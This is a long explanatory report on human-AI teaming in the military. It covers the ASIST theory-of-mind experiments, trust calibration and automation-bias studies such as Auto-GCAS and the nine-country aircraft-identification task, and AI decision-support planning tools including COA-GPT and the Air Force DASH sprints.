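DARPA's Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme produced a good test case, in which 57 people played a search-and-rescue mission in Minecraft. Ten high-risk victims were worth 30 points each but died after five minutes, while 24 low-risk victims were worth 10 points each. A device signalled at each door which type of victim was inside. One third of the players learned what the signals meant and the value of prioritising high-risk victims, one third learned only the value of prioritising them, and the rest learned neither.

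Suppose a player sees the signal for "low-risk victims only" and walks past the room. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 60% of players who know the signals would do this, but only 20% of players in each of the other two groups. If the system started by treating all three groups as equally likely, it should now estimate a 60% probability that the player knows the signals. If the player walks past another room with the same signal, and the two choices are independent, the probability rises to about 82%. The system can use this estimate to predict where the player will go next.

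The same logic applies to goals and to workload, though the clues to workload are different. In 2013, the researcher Joseph Lyons proposed that a robot should sense when its operator is tired or distressed, say so, and recommend taking on more of the work. But a pilot who stops answering messages might be overloaded, concentrating well, or cut off by a failed radio.

### What the ASIST experiments found

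Huang et al. compared AI agents built by several research institutions with three graduate students who watched recordings of the Minecraft missions. The students correctly inferred a player's training about 62% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The three agents that attempted this task scored 64%, 75% and 80%. The students correctly predicted which type of victim a player would rescue next about 67% of the time, and the agents scored 70%, 76% and 96%.

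The agents did better than the students, but the comparison was uneven. The agents had survey answers and exact logs of every action, while the students watched video once and couldn't replay it. Any victim that a student missed counted as a wrong prediction. The task was also much narrower than anything in a headquarters, because the agents had to choose among only three known kinds of training, and a commander's purpose isn't limited to a short list of known options.

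This kind of inference is hard for anyone because people often know something and don't act on it. One student observed a player who had learned both lessons but spent the first mission saving whichever victim came first, and wrongly concluded that the player had learned neither.

*Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023), a later ASIST study, tested whether advisers with these abilities could help. Teams made up of a medic, an engineer and a transporter searched a collapsed building while an AI adviser sent them text messages. Teams scored higher when a larger share of the messages gave them useful information, such as where a victim was (a correlation of 0.32), or updated them on the mission (0.25). They scored lower when a larger share of the messages offered encouragement (−0.24).

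Encouragement made up 30% of all messages, and in one trial the adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. This may have been distracting, but the findings are correlations, and an adviser may have encouraged some teams because they were struggling.

Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, reanalysed transcripts from 111 of these teams. Their software sorted the conversations into eight patterns, and teams with some patterns scored much higher than teams with others. From the first tenth of a transcript, it correctly identified the whole conversation's pattern 47% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the most common pattern. From the first half, it was right 90% of the time. An adviser could use this to spot a struggling team early. However, the later figures overstate how well the software forecasts, because the portion it had already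 read was also part of the full transcript that determined the pattern.

Jalal-Kamali and colleagues also found that teams with any of the six AI advisers moved between conversation patterns differently from teams without an adviser, while teams with a human adviser didn't differ detectably. The AI advisers were therefore associated with changes in how people talked, but this doesn't show that they helped. The teams without an adviser looked better on some measures, but they also seem to have been stronger teams, with 16 of their 28 trials falling into the three best patterns, compared with 9 of 28 for one of the AI advisers.

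In another experiment, teams disposed of bombs in a simulation and could answer their AI adviser by choosing from set replies. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025), which reports the experiment, notes that earlier work had found no conclusive evidence that artificial theory of mind improved agent performance or interactions. The teams' ratings of their adviser can't settle the question either, because teams with more aptitude for the task or for teamwork gave higher ratings, but a team's performance made no significant difference to its rating.

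These advisers watched people but showed little of what they had concluded about them. The 2018 review of the transparency model recommends two-way transparency, in which the person and the system each show their goals, reasoning and predictions. The squad robot did a little of this by displaying what it inferred the squad was doing. If the display shows the squad resting when the squad is actually taking cover, a soldier can see the mistake but also needs a way to correct it, which the robot in the experiment didn't yet have.

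### Measuring whether understanding is mutual

Researchers usually measure a shared mental model by questioning each team member separately. Members might rate how closely pairs of ideas are related, such as "enemy fire" and "robot halts", and the researcher turns each person's ratings into a network of links. One simple score is the number of links that both people have divided by the number that at least one of them has. If two soldiers' networks contain ten distinct links in total and seven appear in both, the score is 0.7.

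A score like this assumes that people's answers reflect the knowledge that guides their behaviour. That assumption is reasonable, if imperfect, for two soldiers with the same training. It makes much less sense for a route planner, which may have only a numerical penalty for each map square and no concept of enemy fire to rate. A language model can fill in the questionnaire, but its ratings may have little to do with what it would recommend during a mission.

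Similarity can also be the wrong goal. A sergeant needs to know when a robot's camera is likely to fail, but not how the robot processes the images. And a team can get a high similarity score because its members share the same mistake. The soldiers who trusted the old map would have agreed completely about the bridge, so researchers also need to compare each member's answers with the facts.

Prediction is a better test of mutual understanding in a mixed team. A researcher can ask a soldier what the robot will do if it loses its radio link, then cut the link and see. The researcher can also have the system predict which route the soldier will choose. The pauses in the squad robot study and the victim predictions in ASIST work roughly like this, and neither requires a person and a machine to store knowledge in the same form. The test should include unfamiliar situations, because someone can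 learn how a robot behaves on one route without knowing why.

Researchers also have to measure performance separately from understanding. When van den Bosch and colleagues used learning interventions in a simulated rescue task, people came to understand their robot partner better, but the team didn't perform any better.

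## Trust calibration and how it differs between military applications

A soldier who understands an AI system still has to decide, each time, whether to rely on it. Trust calibration means matching trust to what the system can do in the situation at hand. An officer whose trust in a system is right on average can still use it poorly. People also seem to trust some kinds of military systems too much and others too little.

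### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023), a study from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, follows John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behavior, such as following a recommendation or letting a vehicle navigate on its own. Trustworthiness is how well the system does its job in the conditions it actually meets. For example, software that spots vehicles in drone footage may be trustworthy over desert but useless over snow.

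Researchers measure trust with questionnaires. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), people searching for undersea threats rated twelve statements about the software that pointed out targets, some about confidence and reliability and others about suspicion and deception. Researchers measure reliance by watching what people do, and trustworthiness by comparing the system's output with known answers.

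How much people rely on a system may not match how much they trust it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with civilians of similar age and education. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average trust in AI was 0.61 and the civilians' was 0.59. Yet after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst, cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and civilians 23%. An overloaded operator may also rely on a system they distrust because they have no time to do the job themselves.

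In a 2015 review, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in automation into dispositional, situational and learned trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality and changes slowly. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the risk, the workload and how confident the person feels about doing the task alone. Learned trust comes first from a system's reputation and then from using it. An officer who is generally wary of computers might still rely on routing software late at night when busy with other problems, then stop using it after it sends a truck into a flooded ford.

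That last reaction may be excessive. According to Mayer, people often expect a machine to work perfectly, and when it makes a mistake, they can go straight from trusting it too much to trusting it too little. Laboratory studies may miss what happens afterwards. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of a real-world automation system, notes that some aspects of trust may take longer to develop than an experiment allows.

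### Why matching the average is not enough

Suppose a program recommends one of two roads and is correct 80 times in 100. Because there are only two roads, an officer who rejects incorrect advice takes the correct road. Over-reliance is the share of incorrect advice the officer accepts, and under-reliance is the share of correct advice the officer rejects.

| How the officer treats the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right decisions in 100 |
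|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 20% | 68 |
| Always accepts | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Accepts selectively | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 40% | 5% | 88 |

The officer who accepts 80% of recommendations at random does worst, even though their reliance exactly matches the system's reliability. The selective officer accepts almost as many recommendations (84) but makes 20 more right decisions, because most of the advice they reject is wrong. Matching average trust to reliability is therefore not enough, and the officer also needs a way to tell good advice from bad in each case.

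If *r* is the system's reliability, *o* is over-reliance and *u* is under-reliance, the share of right decisions is

r × (1 − u) + (1 − r) × (1 − o).

The formula implies that as a system improves, the person checking it has to become much better at finding errors, or else intervene only with a specific reason for doubt. For example, the selective officer might get a better program that is right 98 times in 100 but keep the same habits. Rejecting 5% of the right advice would then lose about five good decisions, while catching 60% of the wrong advice would save only about one. The officer would be right about 94 times in 100, compared with 98 for someone who accepts everything.

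The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they aren't in war. If wrongly approving a strike kills civilians and wrongly refusing one delays it by ten minutes, checking can be worthwhile even when it reduces the number of correct decisions.

### Mayer's three kinds of application

Mayer argues that calibration problems depend on what the AI is for, and divides military uses into data analysis, autonomous systems and decision support. Some systems fall into more than one group.

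Data analysis includes software that chooses radio frequencies, translates speech or combines sensor readings into one picture. People are likely to trust it too readily, perhaps without knowing how far AI has shaped what they see. Autonomous systems, such as uncrewed aircraft and ground robots, are hard to overlook, and Mayer thinks it may be harder to get people to trust them enough. An Australian study Mayer cites found deep-seated scepticism about autonomous weapons among service members. With decision support, uncritical acceptance is again a problem, but a commander may also be directing many autonomous machines and has to consider the political and legal consequences of what they do.

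Mayer holds that the potential consequences of misplaced trust are smallest in data analysis, greater in autonomous systems and greatest in decision support. Mayer also holds that trust accumulates in layers. Soldiers have to trust processed sensor data before they can work beside a vehicle that uses it to steer, and a commander who accepts an AI-generated plan depends on the data, the vehicles and the planning software together. If that is right, training planners alone can't fix misplaced trust in a planning system.

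### AI that people do not notice

The claim about unnoticed AI is plausible but hard to test, because asking radar operators how much they trust the software that filters the signal tells them the filter exists. Operators who don't know about the filter rely on it without having any attitude towards it, so they have no trust to calibrate.

Accidents provide some indirect evidence. Mayer, drawing on the journalist William Langewiesche, describes how a faulty airspeed reading confused the crew of Air France flight 447 in 2009. They were so used to automated flying aids that they failed to make fairly simple corrections. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) recounts how, in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, a bad sensor reading led flight-control software to push the aircraft into repeated dives. In all these accidents, the crews had to deal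 with automation that acted on or passed along false information, though none of the aircraft carried AI in the modern sense.

The Patriot air-defence missile provides a military parallel. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute two accidents in 2003, which killed three people, partly to failures in its automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe. Operators' established practice was to leave the automated settings on. The think tank CNAS (2017) similarly notes that armed forces' long experience with near-autonomous air defence "has not all been positive".

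People sometimes trust data analysis software too little, though over-trust is likelier when they don't notice the software. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

These cases also count against Mayer's ranking of the stakes. A wrong identification by an air-defence system can kill an aircrew within minutes, while a planning program that overestimates fuel use may delay a convoy by half a day. The harm from misplaced trust seems to depend less on the category than on what people do with the output and whether they have time to correct it.

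### Pilots and automatic collision avoidance

The best field evidence about trust in an autonomous military system comes from the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which takes the controls when a crash is seconds away. The US Air Force began fielding it in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Pilots can switch it off, so it saves lives only if they trust it enough to leave it on.

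In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed fifteen test pilots. The pilots cared most about the system not interfering when they had the aircraft under control. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which were often false and couldn't help an unconscious pilot.

To find out when an intervention would annoy pilots, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their own comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. There is a short interval between that limit and the last moment when the aircraft can still clear the ground. The system has to act within this interval, which the developers called the "nuisance budget", so it takes over only when most pilots would already have reacted.

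The test pilots gave other reasons for trusting the system. They had seen it work in testing, where it approached its goal of preventing 98% of such crashes. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move together as the system gets close to acting, so its intervention does not surprise the pilot. The recovery manoeuvre is also one that pilots already learn. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who studied the engineers' side of the project, attribute its success partly to how well the engineers and test pilots understood each other's way of working.

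Operational pilots also came to accept Auto-GCAS. Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* reports that they initially disliked the idea of a system that takes control, and credits the system with saving four pilots since 2014. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes one of them, a foreign trainee who lost consciousness on a training flight in May 2016. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the study's first year and concluded that they generally trusted the system appropriately. The pilots kept a healthy scepticism, tended to blame faults on hardware, and took account of the lives the system had saved.

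This history fits Mayer's view that autonomous systems have to overcome distrust, not the general rule that people start out expecting machines to be perfect. But interviews can't measure rates of over-reliance or under-reliance, so "appropriately" is the researchers' judgement. Trust in collision avoidance is also unusually easy to calibrate, because the system does one thing and pilots know from their own flying when it should happen. A pilot working with an uncrewed wingman that searches, manoeuvres and carries weapons has many more behaviours to learn and will rarely see most of them.

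Even a pilot who judges the system's reliability perfectly could use up the extra safety by flying lower. Lyons and colleagues worried that the chevrons might encourage pilots to take more risks near the ground, and Ho and colleagues later found that the display could change how pilots flew. Christianson and colleagues describe the same tendency among drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front.

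### Advice on targets and plans

For decision support, Mayer relies mainly on two older experiments. In one, pilots who received a computer's recommendations on removing ice did better than unaided pilots when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. In the other, operators redirected Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, and seemed more willing to accept recommendations as the level of automation rose. This is evidence that a system's design, not just its accuracy, affects how readily people defer to it. But choosing a missile for a new target is a much narrower task than choosing a course of action, and a commander comparing whole plans has more time and more reasons to object.

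Better software may make people more likely to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people did this more often when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Mayer's claim about layers has the least direct evidence, but arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose image software identifies river crossings correctly 95% of the time, a ground vehicle correctly reports whether it can get across 95% of the time, and a planning program picks the best route 95% of the time when its inputs are right. If the errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time. A staff that had tested the planning program only on correct inputs would trust it too much.

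People may not need to build trust layer by layer. A staff could test the planning program with the real cameras and vehicles attached and learn how often the whole chain works, without judging the image software separately. But a bad result wouldn't show which part had failed, and the overall success rate could change as soon as someone replaced a sensor.

Mayer also notes a problem specific to war. People find it easier to trust a machine that behaves the same way every time, but such a machine is also easier for an adversary to anticipate. Developers can vary the machine's behaviour to avoid this, but that makes it less predictable to its own side.

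### A nine-country experiment on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn ran an unusually large experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a few identifying features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten harder rounds in which they had either ten or seven seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

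After answering, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. In some rounds they received none, and their first answer was final. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

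Overall, people changed their answer 23% of the time when they could. How often they did so after AI advice depended on their background in AI, measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

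Confidence in one's own ability mattered too. After AI advice, people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who had got every round right. People were more willing to follow a well-tested human analyst than a well-tested algorithm, but they were more willing to follow the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

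The 20–25–16 curve shows that people with a moderate AI background are the most easily swayed by AI advice, but it does not show that they are the worst at telling good advice from bad. Changing an answer is not the same as over-reliance, since someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The researchers had also randomised the advice so that it was right only about half the time, which means a participant who ignored all of it would have lost nothing on average. Most participants had little skill at the task themselves, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, which is close to guessing.

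Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence on that question. Among people who did poorly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This is much closer to the kind of calibration in the two-road example.

### West Point cadets and the same task

Kahn and colleagues gave this task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

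When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These figures correspond most closely to over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues also report 3.9% and 9.0%, but those are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including trials when the AI was right. The cadets still did better after adjustment for practice scores, trust in AI, AI background, age and sex.

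Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. West Point teaches all cadets about AI, and the cadets were more likely than civilians to see many beneficial uses for it, but less likely to think it more accurate than people. But AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice in this analysis, so general knowledge of AI may not be what protected the cadets. The surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers from one course at one academy.

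Alternatively, the cadets may just have been harder to persuade. They changed their answers less often whatever the source of the advice, and a cadet who ignored every recommendation would have an over-reliance rate of zero. They did, sensibly, switch nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so this shows that cadets pay attention to a system's credentials, not that they can spot its errors.

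Settling the matter requires knowing how often each group rejected *right* advice. Kahn and colleagues report nearly equal figures, 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, and conclude that training had not reduced aversion to algorithms. These figures are probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets, with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, should produce about 524 trials *in total*, and the analysis contains 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting the advice. The experiment is informative about over-reliance but leaves under-reliance among cadets largely unknown.

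It also tests only one half of automation bias, which is following a wrong recommendation. It does not test whether participants miss a threat when the system does not flag it, the error that unnoticed AI in a sensor would be most likely to cause.

### Displayed confidence

One proposed remedy is for the system to show its confidence in each recommendation. Suppose the road program marks 60 of its 100 recommendations as high confidence. It gets 57 of those and 23 of the other 40 right, so its overall record is still 80 out of 100. An officer who accepts the 60 and works out the other 40 independently, getting 30 right, makes 87 correct decisions.

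This works only if the labels are accurate and the officer is better than the program at the cases it finds hard. Mayer warns that a system's estimate of its own confidence can suffer from the same weaknesses as the rest of its reasoning. A system that has never encountered a flooded ford may misjudge one and still report high confidence.

A confidence display helps only if people use it. Uncertainty displays helped students reject bad plans in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment discussed earlier, but those students weren't under fire. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that people generally over-trust a machine's recommendations under high stress. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to whether an algorithm had been extensively tested. Confidence displays may therefore help people least if they already distrust the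 system.

### Training, phased introduction and a liaison

Most proposals include training. Christianson and colleagues, two of whom are serving US officers, want training to cover the system's limits and the habits that lead people to misuse it, such as taking more risks when they feel protected. They would monitor operators as well as the AI, much as some cars use cameras to check that the driver is watching the road. They would also introduce systems gradually, starting in training. One Air Force wing plans to start by using machine learning to reprogram aircraft software faster, before moving to systems that adjust to threats in near-real time.

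Former US Air Force secretary Frank Kendall has argued that simulations and exercises will be key to trust between operators and the service's new uncrewed combat aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). The collision-avoidance studies support this, since seeing the system work was one of the main reasons pilots trusted it. But an exercise in which the machine always works would raise trust without calibrating it. Crews also need to see it fail, preferably in the conditions that make it fail in combat. Heather Roff and David Danks, whose work Mayer discusses, similarly distinguish between low-risk basic training and exercises that simulate a battlefield.

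General education about AI is probably less useful than training on a specific system. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, writes that a RAND report recommends certificates that airmen could accumulate over time. Such courses can explain why AI makes mistakes, but a planner also needs to know when a particular program makes them, and the next software update may make that knowledge outdated. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* calls for standards that users must meet before they operate a system. It also warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, so training can't make up for every bad design.

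Roff and Danks suggest giving each unit a liaison who would work with its autonomous system closely enough to learn how it behaves. The rest of the unit, who already trust the liaison, could then rely on that person's judgement of the system. Test pilots arguably did something similar for collision avoidance by trying it at length before ordinary squadrons received it.

Training one member of a unit as its liaison to the machine saves training time and gives the unit someone who can tell the others when not to rely on it, such as in bad weather. But if the liaison trusts the machine too much, the rest of the unit will too, and if the liaison is killed or posted elsewhere, the unit loses most of what it knew about the machine. Mayer acknowledges that the approach has limits and cites no trial of it. It would be fairly easy to test by comparing squads that train together on a robot with squads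 that train one member for longer.

Research budgets may have slowed progress on all of this. CSET found the word "trust" in only 18 of the 789 autonomy-related components and 11 of the 287 AI-related components of US military research programmes. This count is a crude measure, because a project on clearer explanations might serve the same purpose without using the word. CSET's more important criticism is that developers try to build trust by making the machine reliable and transparent, and pay too little attention to differences between the people and units who will use it.

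### The 2026 debate over airmen's trust and commanders' judgement

By September 2026, trust in AI had become a practical concern for the US Air Force. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the service's future plans depend on whether airmen will trust AI, and that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, describes experts' concern about fast and reckless enemy agents that may not operate under the same oversight. Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*, reports the bluntest case for delegation, in which Kendall compares machines with human operators.

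Some evidence supports Kendall. An AI system beat a top F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight in a DARPA contest. In virtual US Army experiments that Mayer describes, people tended to micromanage their drone swarms and consistently lost to units under AI control. But "comfortable" is the wrong goal if it only means that airmen accept more of the machine's proposals. The officer in the two-road example who always accepts them is comfortable but still makes 20 mistakes in 100.

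Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, fear that constant deference to AI will damage commanders' judgement. They draw on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that a commander needs *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. Officers develop it by making decisions, so an officer who mostly approves a machine's decisions may never acquire it. They propose written accounts of a commander's reasoning, exercises in challenging the AI's advice, logs of possible bias, and a way to keep working without the software.

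The mechanism is plausible and fits the older finding that operators' manual skills fade when automation does the work, but the size of its effect on commanders is not yet known. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat write that people in high-stakes settings accept demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time. That is far above the 8% and 18% in the aircraft task, and above the roughly 45% for students who saw only a recommendation in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment. Acceptance of wrong advice evidently varies widely with the task and the display, so a single range for "high-stakes settings" isn't a safe basis for doctrine.

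Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. The supporting list of incidents that harmed civilians combines AI classification errors with other failures, such as the wrong coordinates in the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, so it can't show how often AI was the cause. Requiring a person to verify each strike also doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors, because that depends on having time, independent information and a real possibility of saying no.

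Kendall's advice is easiest to defend for fast, repeated tasks with clear results, such as pulling up before a crash. Testers can measure how reliable the machine is at these tasks, and once it is reliable enough, a human veto mostly adds mistakes. In command decisions, by contrast, each situation is partly new, and no one has a reliable figure for how often an AI-generated campaign plan is right. Commanders therefore have good reason to keep forming their own view before they look at the AI's plan.

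The logs that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want could help measure calibration in real headquarters, but they would reveal much more of commanders' over-reliance than of their under-reliance. If a commander accepts a bad plan, its failure is usually visible, but nobody finds out what a rejected plan would have achieved. A service that judged its officers by these logs could end up teaching them to reject advice they should have taken.

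## Decision support for tactical analysis and planning

A commander who wants to test an AI system's plan needs to know how the system produced it. Planning software turns incoming reports into a map of the situation, then turns the map into a list of possible plans. An early mistake can be hard to spot in the finished plan.

### From scattered reports to a list of plans

Suppose the staff of the relief convoy receives two reports about the road to the northern bridge. A drone has filmed three trucks 2.0 km from the bridge, give or take about 100 metres. A radio direction finder places a transmitter 2.6 km from the bridge, give or take 300 metres.

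The software first fuses the data. It puts both reports on the same clock and map grid, then checks whether they could describe the same trucks. The reported positions are 600 metres apart and their combined error is about 316 metres (the square root of 100² + 300²), so a match is plausible. The software then averages the two positions, weighting each by one over the square of its error. The result is 2.06 km, with an error of about 95 metres.

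If the match is wrong, the map shows one group when there are two on the road. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so two villagers repeating one rumour would count as two confirmations, and the software's confidence would rise without new evidence.

Next, the software classifies what it has found. It might give a 70% chance that the trucks belong to the armed group and a 30% chance that they belong to farmers. If the labelled map, which staffs call the tactical picture, then shows only a plain red symbol, an officer can't tell whether the chance that the trucks belong to the armed group is 70% or 99%.

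The US Air Force divides the next step, generating options, into three decisions, according to the official account *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). "Perceive actionable entity" means recommending what could be done about a target. "Match effector" means ranking the weapons or other capabilities that could do it. "Generate battle COAs" (courses of action) means adding the support that the chosen capability needs. For example, a helicopter sent to scare off the trucks might need a drone to guide it and fuel to get home.

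Constraints keep the list of options manageable. Three routes, four departure times and five possible escorts make 60 combinations, but the software discards any that break a rule, such as a fuel limit or a ban on fording the river in daylight.

The software can then score the remaining plans, often by simulating each one many times with different weather, breakdowns and enemy moves. Suppose that, on average, 36 trucks arrive in 8 hours by the northern route and 39 arrive in 14 hours by the southern track. The southern track is better only if an hour's delay matters less than half a truck. Someone has to decide how to weigh delay against trucks delivered, and a planner who sees only the final ranking may not realise that someone made this decision.

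Finally, the system presents its options. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind much of this work, distinguishes a human in the loop, who helps to build the decision, from a human on the loop, who receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted and prioritised and makes the final choice. The human on the loop is much less likely to notice that the two reports concerned different trucks.

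### Optimisers and language models

An optimiser searches for the highest-scoring plan that meets every constraint. Suppose a convoy has two drones, one to watch the hills and one to check the ford. Drone A would succeed 90% of the time at the hills and 80% at the ford. Drone B would succeed 85% of the time at the hills but only 30% at the ford.

A hurried planner might send the best drone to the hills first, which leaves B at the ford and gives 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 expected successes. An optimiser compares both assignments and sends A to the ford, for 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65. In general, it picks the assignments *x* that maximise

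Σ pᵢⱼ vⱼ xᵢⱼ,

where *pᵢⱼ* is the chance that drone *i* succeeds at task *j*, *vⱼ* is the value of that task, and *xᵢⱼ* is 1 if the drone gets the task and 0 if it doesn't. Constraints say that each drone can do only one task and each task gets one drone.

For a small problem like this one, the optimiser can guarantee the best answer to the problem as written. But somebody has to write the problem down in numbers, and the optimiser can't account for anything they leave out. A language model can work from the commander's own words and a photograph of the map, and a planner can correct it in a sentence. However, the model's plan is not guaranteed to be the best, or even to obey every constraint.

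*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early language-model planner from the US Army Research Laboratory. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which is far less capable than today's models. Without retraining the model, the researchers gave it excerpts from military doctrine, such as descriptions of a flank attack and an area defence, along with the mission, the terrain and a list of every unit's type and position. The model returned a named plan with a short description and one command for each unit, and revised the plan when a person asked for changes.

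The researchers tested the system in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. A friendly force of 16 units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times.

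COA-GPT, working from text alone and without human feedback, scored higher on average than programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). The best of those programs needed 112,000 simulated battles of training, while COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds. After two rounds of feedback, its best version scored 3.4% below a human expert. It also lost more friendly units than the other methods. The score only partly reflects these losses, because losing one friendly unit while destroying one enemy unit leaves it unchanged.

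The expert steered units by mouse and keyboard throughout the battle, whereas COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start and could not react afterwards, so comparing the two doesn't really test planning skill. This difference handicaps COA-GPT and probably explains some of its losses. However, the enemy defended fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol, which suits a plan that never changes.

The "human feedback" was also the same two instructions every time, one of which was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The results therefore show that the model could follow good tactical advice, but not that a commander reading an unfamiliar plan would know what advice to give.

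Language models might provide a more active simulated opponent, which would make for a harder test of a plan. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites studies in which language models generated strategic responses against simulated adversaries, and predicts that these models will become important in wargaming. However, if one model writes the plan and a similar model plays the enemy, both may overlook the same countermove.

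A language model can turn the commander's intent into a formal problem, which an optimiser can solve, and the language model can then explain the answer. The staff would need to check the translation from intent to formal problem most carefully, because the optimiser will solve the problem it is given even if that problem is wrong.

### The first two DASH experiments

The best-known military trials of decision-support tools are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, software companies spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building small programs for one part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Military operators test the programs in simulated combat and tell the developers what to fix.

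In April 2025, DASH 1 tested software for the first of the three decisions, identifying what could be done about a target. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that four company teams and one military coding team worked with American and Canadian air battle managers. The operators first completed a scenario with their usual tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software, which cut average decision time sevenfold. The programs responded to more than twice as many problems as the operators had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

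All the crews worked without the software first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Giving half of them the software first would have separated its effect from that of practice.

DASH 2 followed in July 2025 with six companies and a military team. The programs had to choose the best weapon system for an identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the programs made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, with similar accuracy. Two companies' programs each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One change to another algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

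Other officials gave different numbers. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude says the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. That would make the software about 120 times faster but give it only about three times as many options. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund says the software was 16 times faster. The figures may describe different tasks or companies, or some may include the time people took to decide. Without a full report, it's hard to know which one to use.

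Claude also said that not all of the software's options were viable. In one example, the software matched a target with a weapon that relies on an infrared sensor, although the sky was cloudy. A weapons officer would probably catch that error at once in a list of ten options, but might miss it in a list of several hundred.

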